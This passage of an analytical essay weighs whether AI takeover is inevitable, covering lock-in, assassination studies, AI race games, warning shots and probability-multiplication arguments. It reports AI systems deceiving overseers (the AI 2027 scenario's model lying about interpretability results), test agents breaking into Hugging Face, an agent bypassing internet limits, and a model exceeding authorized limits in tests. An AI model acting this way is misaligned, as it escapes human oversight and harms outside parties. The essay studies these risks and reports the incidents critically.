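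His point about concentration is strongest for the next few years. If chips and methods keep improving, more groups will be able to afford what only two or three can afford now, and governments would have to restrain all of them. A delay could still change the outcome, because thirty more years of research might produce safer methods.

### Temporary luck and permanent results

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that accidents of history could have lasting effects, whereas people who think that competition decides everything usually expect those effects to fade. History has changed constantly so far, but MacAskill thinks that AI could end this change within the lifetimes of people now living, much as a roulette ball stops when it drops into a slot. He thinks that whatever happened to be true at that point could stay true for as long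 as civilization lasts.

His clearest example is a government that dominates the world after people have built AI as capable as themselves. It writes a constitution and trains an AI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives that AI control of the police and the army, and stores copies in several places. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they haven't drifted. This would be like summoning the framers of the US Constitution to settle every dispute about what they meant.

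Other limits on permanent rule could also fail. Death ends a dictator's rule, but if Stalin could have made digital copies of himself, they would not have had to die, and he could have staffed his whole government with them. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, but people able to design the next generation could make it share their views.

Forethought takes its definition of lock-in from an earlier paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then, and much less afterwards. The feature can keep changing, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has narrowed. Pólya's urn also locks in, but gradually, and no single draw marks the moment. An AI takeover would be one of several kinds of lock-in. MacAskill expects uncertainty about the value of the future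 (measured as variance) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (a very sharp acceleration in AI progress) starting within ten years at over one in three. Both figures are his personal judgments.

A reader of that summary asked what would happen if several immortal institutions had conflicting values. They might fight forever, and natural selection would then keep shaping the result. This is a serious objection because, on MacAskill's account, lock-in requires something to end the disruption from rivals. He suggests that one power might come to dominate, that countries might sign treaties which AIs enforce, or that territory in space might be so easy to defend that whoever settled it first could keep it.

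Competition might make it nearly certain that somebody builds very capable AI, but who is ahead when the competition stops might still depend on luck. Someone could accept most of what Mechanize says about automation and still think that accidents in the next few decades will matter more than any before them.

### What a belief in inevitability implies about acting

According to the idle argument, a puzzle recorded by Cicero, there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill, because if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Similarly, a smoke alarm still works if its owner was always going to install it.

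The idle argument would work only if the outcome were the same whatever anyone did. Mechanize comes close to saying this about automation, but it also says that people can speed it up, and it ends its essay by advertising for engineers. Drago finds this inconsistent, because someone who really believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it. He compares Mechanize to Marx, who held that revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one.

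That goes a little too far, since a person may reasonably want to speed up something good. But if engineers can bring the date forward, other people can push it back, and the date affects how much time anyone has to make AI safe. Similarly, an engineer who says that somebody else would do her job anyway may be right that her leaving would delay the work by only a week. But if the work is dangerous, she still has to ask how much that week matters and whether others would leave too.

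Mistakenly believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Dotson (2015) studies how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable, and regards that belief as an obstacle to democratic control. In the second version of the game above, a country that is sure its rival will build should build too, even if the rival was ready to hold back. Dafoe's warning to 80,000 Hours concerns the opposite mistake. People who underestimate competition may spend their effort on changes that the system will fully counteract, when they could have looked for changes that would last.

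## Whether warnings and single events can change the course

Researchers can study many events similar to the Soviet false alarm in which something trivial, such as the path of a bullet, decided the result, even though nobody can rerun the night of the alarm with a different officer on duty.

### Assassins who hit and assassins who missed

In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded there. He left early to catch a train because bad weather had stopped him from flying back to Berlin. In 1976 somebody threw a grenade at the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin, but it bounced off his chest and killed several bystanders.

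Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, treat accidents like these as a natural experiment. They searched newspaper archives for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of these, and 59 leaders died. Jones and Olken then compared the countries whose leaders died with those whose leaders survived. Comparing each country before and after an assassination would have been misleading, because attempts tend to come at unsettled times. For instance, war more than doubles the chance of an attempt, and a country at war might change its government anyway.

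The method works only if luck decides which leaders die. Jones and Olken checked eight features of the countries and leaders, such as the leader's age and whether the country was at war. Only population differed noticeably between the leaders who died and those who survived, and with eight comparisons there is about a one in three chance that at least one will differ that much by luck. They also allowed for the choice of weapon, since guns killed the leader about 30% of the time and bombs only 7%.

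When an assassination attempt killed an autocrat, his country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy within about a year than when he survived. The gap was 19 points after ten years but had largely faded after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect, perhaps because elections, parliaments and courts limit what one leader can change.

The evidence on war is weaker. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts and shorten large ones, but it had no visible effect on whether new wars began. Jones and Olken write that, taken literally, this suggests the First World War might have started even if Franz Ferdinand had lived. But he isn't in their data, because he was the heir to the throne and not the ruler, and an average over many assassination attempts can't show what would have happened in one.

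A single bullet can therefore matter a great deal, yet someone who knew only that an attempt was coming could predict very little from it. About three attempts in four fail, and failure seems to push a country slightly away from democracy. Jones and Olken's rough estimates are a move of 6 or 7 points towards democracy if the leader dies and 2 points away from it if he survives. The average effect of an attempt is then about 0.25 × 6.5 − 0.75 × 2, or 0.1 points. (These estimates are less secure than the others, because they compare years with attempts to years without them.)

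By the same reasoning, a forecaster who expects surprises, but doesn't know whether they will make AI takeover more or less likely, should expect a wider range of outcomes without changing her overall probability much. If AI is like national politics, accidents will matter most where one person or a small group can make decisions with little restraint.

### Forty-three games about an AI race

The tabletop exercise Intelligence Rising lets people play through the development of AI repeatedly, which is impossible in reality. Teams usually represent the United States, China and two technology companies, and each turn covers about two years. The teams choose policies and research projects, some of them in secret, and work towards "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights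 from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between 2020 and 2024.

The games differed in many ways. In about a third of the most recent ones, China invaded Taiwan and took over its chip factories. In a few, somebody used nuclear weapons. American elections sometimes wrecked an earlier president's agreement. But much of what happened recurred from game to game. When research was public, the companies almost always raced. Governments reacted late, and usually to the problems of the previous generation of AI. Losing the supply of chips slowed progress without stopping it. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so holding back one of them would have changed little.

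No team delayed deploying that AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. If the games were independent and each had a 7% chance of a delay, 43 games in a row without one would happen less than one time in 20.

This is good evidence about how the game plays out, but weak evidence about what would happen in the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in written records for only 17 of the games. Players lose nothing real if humanity loses in the game. Perhaps most importantly, teams decide whether to deploy just before the game ends, so a cautious team gives up its prize to protect a future that nobody will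 play. A real company that delays a model can release it later.

The games' endings are even weaker evidence about chance. The facilitators usually rolled dice to decide whether the finished AI was safe, and typically did so even when the teams had kept an agreement to slow down. The dice represent the designers' uncertainty about AI safety, so they can't be evidence that the real outcome is open.

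### One decision in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, splits in two at a single decision. OpenBrain, the leading American AI company, has automated its own research, and its AI has begun secretly pursuing its own goals. Researchers discover that the AI has been lying about the results of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. They suspect it lied because the work could expose it. The discovery leaks and causes an outcry.

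OpenBrain's leaders and senior defence officials must either carry on or go back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding would lose a lot of power by slowing down. If they carry on, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI oversees the building of a robot economy and then kills everyone with a biological weapon. If they slow down, the United States merges its leading AI projects and brings in outside researchers. They switch to a kind of AI whose reasoning people can follow, and build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee.

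In the second story, slowing down is only the first of several things that have to go right. The new, more closely monitored AIs have to make breakthroughs in alignment, the committee has to use its enormous power fairly well, and China's own misaligned superintelligence has to accept a deal that gives it resources in deep space. *AI 2027* says its authors wrote the racing ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular ending. According to a note in *AI 2027*, they found the second ending harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The fork shows that the authors think one decision could matter, but it gives no reason to treat the two endings as equally likely.

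How much the decision could achieve also depends on OpenBrain's competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) starts from the same story but gives OpenBrain two strong American rivals, each only one month behind. If OpenBrain alone paused, a rival would reach the same point about a month later.

### Whether anyone would heed a warning

The discovery in *AI 2027* is a warning shot, a harmful but survivable incident that might prompt stronger precautions. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI risk often assumed things would go very quickly from seeming fine to being lost, with no such incidents along the way. That assumption looks weaker now because AI has developed more gradually and unevenly. Whether anyone would respond to a warning shot matters more than whether one would occur.

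Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, predicts that governments would respond badly to warning shots from AI, citing their response to the COVID pandemic. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to practice by working on pandemic policy, particularly a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought a ban should be far easier to get than restraint on AI, because governments often pay for the laboratories, hardly anyone profits from the experiments, and a pandemic had just killed millions of people. AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. By late 2022, he writes, this effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

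Readers of his post objected that COVID is only one example. Governments acted strongly after the September 11 attacks, fixed the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm, and paid to secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. One reader defended the post by arguing that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. Another suggested that a warning might lead AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

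The opposing view is that incidents would eventually stop deployment if they kept happening and kept getting worse. On this view, it is as hard to imagine companies continuing to release dangerous AI through a string of disasters as to imagine the nuclear powers of the 1950s using their bombs in every war where bombs might have helped. A lot depends on how well quick repairs work. People get many warnings if repairs fail from the start, and have little to be warned about if repairs always work. The worst case is that repairs keep working until the AI is too capable for them.

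*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists features that would make a warning effective. It should come early enough for people to act, make a strong impression, happen suddenly and be unexpected. A failed takeover attempt by an AI that gambled on poor odds might have all four. Most incidents are easier to explain away. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern, who argues that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. By definition the worst didn't happen, so people can disagree about whether the event was a warning or a minor bug.

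### July to October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them.

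Gwern's point applies here. Someone already worried about takeover sees hundreds of AIs cooperating against an outside company without permission, while someone less worried sees a badly secured test in which the agents kept pursuing their task. The attack was sudden and came early, but nobody died, so it was hardly a shock like the September 11 attacks.

Both companies paused some of their work in response. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer pause in its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during faulty tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted some hacking tests and paused its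 riskier training for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tool use. It set no date for resuming and said it would first need to be confident in additional safeguards. A week later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests.

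Some of the people running the companies also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, asking for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he had held back one of Meta's models.

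The American government did less. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes the accord as voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, his government had agreed with China to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents.

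So far this fits what Soares predicted about governments, but the test has been short. Less than three months passed between the break-in and the accord, and one reader of his post pointed out that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to win a major law. The reader who expected companies to act without any change in the law came closer to predicting what happened.

OpenAI's second response partly supports the view that repeated incidents would stop deployment. It was stronger than the first, when OpenAI paused for a fixed period and then launched. This time the pause was open-ended and OpenAI cancelled the release. It also did what no team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising had done, although the prize in the game was much larger than an improved version of a model already on sale. But Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the September incident, and Google announced Gemini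 4 Argon at the end of the month. The longer OpenAI waits while its rivals continue, the more pressure it will be under to resume.

### What would have happened without the break-in

The July break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, may not have caused everything that followed. OpenAI paused training within weeks, but by then it also had a separate concern about its upcoming model, Astra. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and that it stopped any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

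Suppose OpenAI would have released Astra on 20 August if its agents had never attacked anyone. In that case, the break-in delayed the release by two weeks. But if Astra's hacking ability would have delayed the release until September anyway, the break-in caused no extra delay. The observable dates are the same in both cases.

AI incidents, like attempts on leaders' lives, tend to come when much else is changing. More capable models cause more serious incidents, but they also worry executives, attract regulators and bring in more money, so comparing July with September mixes the effect of an incident with the effects of these other changes. Jones and Olken solved this problem for assassinations by comparing successful attempts with failed ones.

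Comparing companies can't show whether OpenAI's break-in made them more cautious, because every large AI company knew about it. None of them can show how a company behaves without a warning. Meta delayed a model without having announced a similar break-in, but since it knew about OpenAI's, the delay isn't good evidence that companies would have become more cautious anyway. There are also far fewer companies to compare than the 251 assassination attempts Jones and Olken studied, and even their conclusions about war were shaky.

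The comparison can also understate a warning's effect. Trump's accord looks like a weak response if one expected a law, but without the incidents there might have been no accord. Other effects would be hard to see. If an engineer read about the break-in and tightened the security of a test, and the next group of agents stayed inside it, there would be no incident to report.

An incident could even speed up AI development. By showing what AI can do, it might persuade investors and generals that they need more of it. Like an assassination attempt, a warning shot could make the future less predictable without making it much safer on average.

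### The climber who asks for chalk

Some philosophers argue that preventing small AI disasters could be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. If she falls now, she will break a few bones, but if she falls from higher up, she will die, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

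They think that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. The simplest version of the argument treats three things as certain: the AI will fail at some point, a failure will be worse the more powerful the AI is, and the safety measure will delay the first failure until the AI is more powerful. It follows that people should not adopt the measure. By this reasoning, if OpenAI fixes the fault behind one break-in and then trains a stronger model, the fix makes the eventual failure worse.

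Few people would be certain of all that, so Cappelen and colleagues also give a version they call non-deterministic. In this version, there are spikes and pillows at the bottom of the cliff, so a fall from higher up is sometimes less harmful, though still worse on average. The second and third premises now concern what people should expect instead of what must happen, and a fourth premise is that you shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things go worse. But the first premise is still that a failure is sure to happen. For AI, they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

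A small calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose that the damage from a first failure grows by 20% a year as AI becomes more powerful, and count a failure in the first year as 1. There is a 40% chance of failure each year without safety measures and a 20% chance with them. If h is the yearly chance and the danger lasts T years, the expected damage is the sum, over each year n from 1 to T, of

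h × (1 − h)<sup>n−1</sup> × 1.2<sup>n−1</sup>

| How long the danger lasts | Expected damage without safety measures | Expected damage with them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 10 years | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| Forever | 1.43 | 5.00 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain, and halving the yearly risk more than triples the expected damage, as the argument says. If researchers find a lasting solution within five years, or governments stop AI from becoming more capable, the same safety measures help, because they improve humanity's chance of avoiding failure altogether. Someone who rejects the first premise can therefore accept the rest of the climber argument and still support safety measures.

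Cappelen and colleagues expect this reply, which they call optimism, and answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They doubt that it can, because every precaution relies at some point on fallible people or devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, since each improvement takes more precision, whereas causing damage takes none. Even if safety and danger kept pace on average, one unlucky period in which danger was ahead would be enough for safety to fail. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they support a prediction of certain failure only if AI keeps growing more powerful and the risk never falls close to zero.

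A second reply is to limit the harm of a failure instead of preventing it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing damage is often harder than causing it. They add that these measures might change when failures happen. If the damage from a failure grows by 20% a year, a failure in year 10 does 5.2 times as much damage as one in year 1. A failure equally likely to happen in year 5 or year 15 does 7.5 times as much on average, although the average date is the same. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit their harm, and that these might be worth having.

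Other critics say that the argument looks at too little of the future. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You should clearly save it, even though the first successful attack will then be a larger one. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that the case of AI is less simple because a small disaster might lead people to prevent larger ones. A good safety record could also attract more investment and make the worst disaster happen sooner.

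That reply makes their argument depend on warning shots. If people respond to small disasters by stopping, then preventing the small ones removes a chance to prevent a large one. If Soares is right and governments hardly respond, letting small disasters happen sacrifices lives for very little gain. Perhaps only a fairly large disaster would make people stop for good, in which case an early, mild one would not be enough. Cappelen and colleagues call this last hope somewhat naive, but admit that they have no decisive argument against it.

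## Combining many uncertain steps and repeated chances

Forecasts of AI takeover depend on how small yearly risks add up. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an explainer from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports estimates from under 1% to over 99%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating such a figure, so each one reflects personal judgement about how hard alignment is, how well governments will respond, and much else. How people combine these judgements can affect the estimate as much as the judgements themselves.

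### Six premises that multiply to 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known estimate made by multiplying probabilities. It sets out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and assigns a credence to each. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as scientific research or military strategy.

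| Premise, if all those above it are true | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
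| The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the credences can produce a change of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the product to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to less than 2%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the same premises reached estimates that differed by about six orders of magnitude.

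Carlsmith's figure is also hard to compare with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence. If his first two premises are true, his estimate rises to about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about two of his credences, the 40% for alignment being much harder and the 40% for the damage growing into disempowerment. Raising both to 100% would bring the estimate to 62%, still not near certainty, because he gave a 35% chance that no trillion-dollar failure would happen. He expected many warning shots beforehand, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

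A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of the steps along one route must then add the probabilities of the other routes. If her route is a sudden disaster, she can leave out gradual disempowerment only if she thinks it has no chance of happening.

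### Survival as the unlikely outcome

Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, reverses this structure. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what human minds can.) He thinks most possible outcomes are disastrous and survival needs many things to go right, so he put the probability of ruin above 90%. He had noticed that people instead thought he was predicting an oddly specific disaster.

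Some items on his list concern the state of the world. There must be a way to use early AI to keep anyone else from destroying the world with theirs, and a leading organization must know about it and accept it. That organization also needs time, so either it must be several years ahead of everyone else or its rivals must all be very cautious. Other items are technical. Researchers must see every lethal problem coming early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study. The rest concern the organization itself. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and nobody can leak the technology.

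If someone picked six items from this list and gave them the same credences that Carlsmith gave his premises, humanity would have a 5% chance of survival. With middling credences, whichever outcome requires many things to happen together will look unlikely.

Carlsmith also reverses his own argument in an appendix. Humanity avoids the catastrophe he describes if any one of his six premises is false, which gives it about a 95% chance. So he and Soares disagree about whether humanity needs only one success or needs nearly everything to succeed.

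If a burglar has a 40% chance of picking any given lock, he will get into a house with three locks on its only door about 6% of the time. If the house has three doors with one lock each, he will get in about 78% of the time. Someone who thinks of AI safety measures as locks on one door will therefore be much more hopeful than someone who thinks of them as locks on separate doors, even if they agree about how good each measure is.

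The real situation probably contains both arrangements. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines them in a formula:

p(doom) = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)p<sub>4</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the probability that somebody builds transformative AI, and p<sub>2</sub> is the probability that it then takes control. In this model, AI in control is harmless only if it is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it. The probabilities of failing each of these conditions are p<sub>3</sub> and p<sub>4</sub>. Doom therefore requires that AI is built, takes control and fails at least one of the two conditions. If p<sub>1</sub> is 80%, p<sub>2</sub> is 50% and the other two are 40% each, the formula gives 26%.

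A reader of Soares's post pointed out that his list assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Another commenter replied that human intelligence is easy to beat, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about three days of playing against itself. That may be a good reason to assign a high probability to an AI victory, but the calculation still has to include that probability. If the list gives a 95% chance of misaligned AI and such an AI would win 60% of the time, the probability of ruin is 57%.

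### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, uses this forecast as his main example of how multiplying probabilities goes wrong. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages. By Silver's reasoning, the two remaining stages left Trump a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

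Yudkowsky thinks people who reason like this tend to make three mistakes. They judge how likely a late stage looks today, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same result. And they avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100%, so anyone who lists enough stages can make any outcome look improbable. For example, giving every stage 80% produces a total of 26% with six stages and 7% with twelve, even if the extra stages only divide up the original ones.

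Yudkowsky says that knowing about the first mistake isn't enough to avoid it, because people who only imagine a surprise change their minds much less than people who experience one. He estimates that with two stages left, the markets must have given Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention. Those numbers would have seemed wildly overconfident to anyone who hadn't seen the markets.

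One nomination can't prove that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against the forecast, because it suggests that the stages were not independent.

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason this way. The example he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" was blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, was to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that each of his estimates did assume that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had considered other routes to revival but thought them very unlikely. He had also decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, and had hoped to reach it. Kaufman accepts that imagining several surprises in a row is hard, and sees this as a reason to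 take such predictions less seriously.

Kaufman adds that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many people will become customers, estimating what share will get through each step and multiplying the shares. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure directly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. These are good reasons not to ban multiplication. But a business can correct its estimates by counting how many people drop out at each step. Estimates about AI takeover can't be corrected this way, because nobody can count how often a trillion-dollar AI failure grows into a takeover.

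People can also make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply the probabilities of independent steps. If someone has a 90% chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks, she has only a 35% chance of opening all ten. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016), a blog post, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people often make this mistake. Outside puzzles, though, success at several stages is usually a reason to expect success at the next.

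Carlsmith had anticipated this charge and warned readers that the number of premises might distort the total. Each of his credences assumes that the earlier premises are true. He answered that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept his credences consistent between versions. A more informative test would be to give the long version to some people and the short one to others, and see whether their totals differed.

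Soares had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he raised the same objection to his own argument, in which he listed things that must go right and concluded that they probably wouldn't all happen. He conceded that the items on his list are correlated, so humanity's chance of survival is greater than the product of the separate chances. Some items can also stand in for others. For instance, with good enough technical solutions, the world might not need to coordinate so well.

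### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose humanity has to get through five steps to survive, and each has a 50% chance of going well. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting through all five is about 3%.

Now suppose that in one world out of five, humanity is competent and has a 90% chance at each step, while in the rest it has only a 40% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But the chance of getting through all five is now

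0.2 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.8 × 0.4<sup>5</sup> = 0.126

or about 13%, four times as high as before. Nearly all of that comes from the competent worlds. Someone living through these steps would gradually learn which kind of world she was in:

| Steps passed so far | Credence that humanity is competent | Chance of passing the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 36% | 58% |
| 2 | 56% | 68% |
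| 3 | 74% | 77% |
| 4 | 86% | 83% |

Multiplying the last column gives 13% again, so multiplication works with correlated steps if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. A forecaster who wrote 50% in every row would make the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver.

Soares had general competence in mind as the link between steps. He wrote that however many problems he listed, his estimate of survival couldn't fall below the probability that he was wrong about how competent humanity would be. That is exactly true only if a competent humanity would pass every step. In the example above, even competent worlds sometimes fail, so ten steps reduce the chance of survival to 7%, well below the 20% chance of competence. If the steps were independent, the chance of survival would be 0.1%.

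Soares didn't find this very comforting, because he thought the response to COVID had already shown how competent humanity was. He said the thing most likely to overturn his whole argument would be humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

Correlation between steps makes whichever outcome needs all of them more likely. Ignoring it makes ruin look too likely on Soares's list, where survival needs every step, but would make catastrophe look too unlikely on Carlsmith's, where catastrophe needs every step. For example, if alignment turns out to be very hard, that difficulty might make failures both more frequent and harder to contain. Carlsmith's credences should already allow for this, but he may not have allowed for it enough.

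Reaching one step towards catastrophe can also make the next less likely. A trillion-dollar failure might frighten governments into shutting down the systems responsible, and a bigger failure might provoke a stronger response.

### How listing alternatives changes a judgement

How people divide up the possibilities affects their estimates even when they don't multiply probabilities. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts the chance of war at 50%, then gives 50% each to a war with Russia and a war with China. These estimates contradict each other unless she expects any war to be against both at once.

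Experts have a similar problem when they judge whether history could have gone differently. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that professional observers of world politics who were strongly committed to a general law of politics, and who liked firm explanations, tended to reject the idea that events they had already explained had nearly turned out otherwise. But when the researchers encouraged experts to work through particular what-if scenarios, many were surprised to find that outcomes they had considered settled began to seem more open.

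The more effort experts put into imagining other histories, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many of them, so Tetlock and Lebow do not conclude that the experts' revised judgments were better. A long list of alternatives can make an outcome look less inevitable than it was, just as a firm explanation can make it look more inevitable.

The same thing could easily happen with forecasts of takeover. Suppose someone first gives takeover a 60% chance, then gives 15% to each of six ways of avoiding it, such as a treaty or an unexpectedly easy solution to alignment. Her numbers add up to 150%, and when she scales them down to 100%, takeover falls to 40%. If she had instead given 60% to avoiding takeover and 15% to each of six ways it could happen, the same scaling would have put takeover at 60%. Which outcome she divides into more scenarios may depend only on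 what she has been reading about.

Tetlock and Lebow describe good judgement as going back and forth between the two ways of asking until the answers agree. A forecaster could list the routes to takeover one day and the routes to avoiding it the next, and wait until the two lists were about equally detailed before choosing a probability. This keeps the length of a list from determining her estimate, though it doesn't show which routes are realistic.

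A list of possible failures, like a list of takeover stories, can make the risk seem higher than it is. Someone who thinks of 20 independent ways for AI safety to fail and gives each a modest-looking 10% chance will conclude that it has an 88% chance of failing.

### Whether what can happen eventually will

The same calculation shows that a small chance, repeated over enough years, becomes a near certainty. If takeover has a 10% chance every year, the probability that it happens within 20 years is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%, and within 50 years it is over 99%. PauseAI's remark that an attempt at takeover is a question of when, not if, is based on this mathematics.

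A yearly risk of takeover makes takeover almost certain in the long run only if the risk stays large enough. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year, to 8%, then 6.4%, perhaps because people keep getting better at making AI safe. The total probability of takeover is then about 40%, however long humanity lasts, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. Nearly all of that 40% comes from the first 20 years.

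Whether takeover is certain eventually depends on whether the yearly risks, added together, grow without limit. The risks in the falling series add up to only 50 percentage points, so humanity keeps a good chance of escaping for ever. If the risk each year were instead 10% divided by the number of the year (10%, then 5%, then 3.3%, and so on), the sum would grow without limit and takeover would be certain eventually. But it would take about 530 years to become 50% likely and about five billion years to become 90% likely. So anyone who calls takeover "inevitable" needs to give a number of years, as Borretti wanted, even if they have a correct proof.

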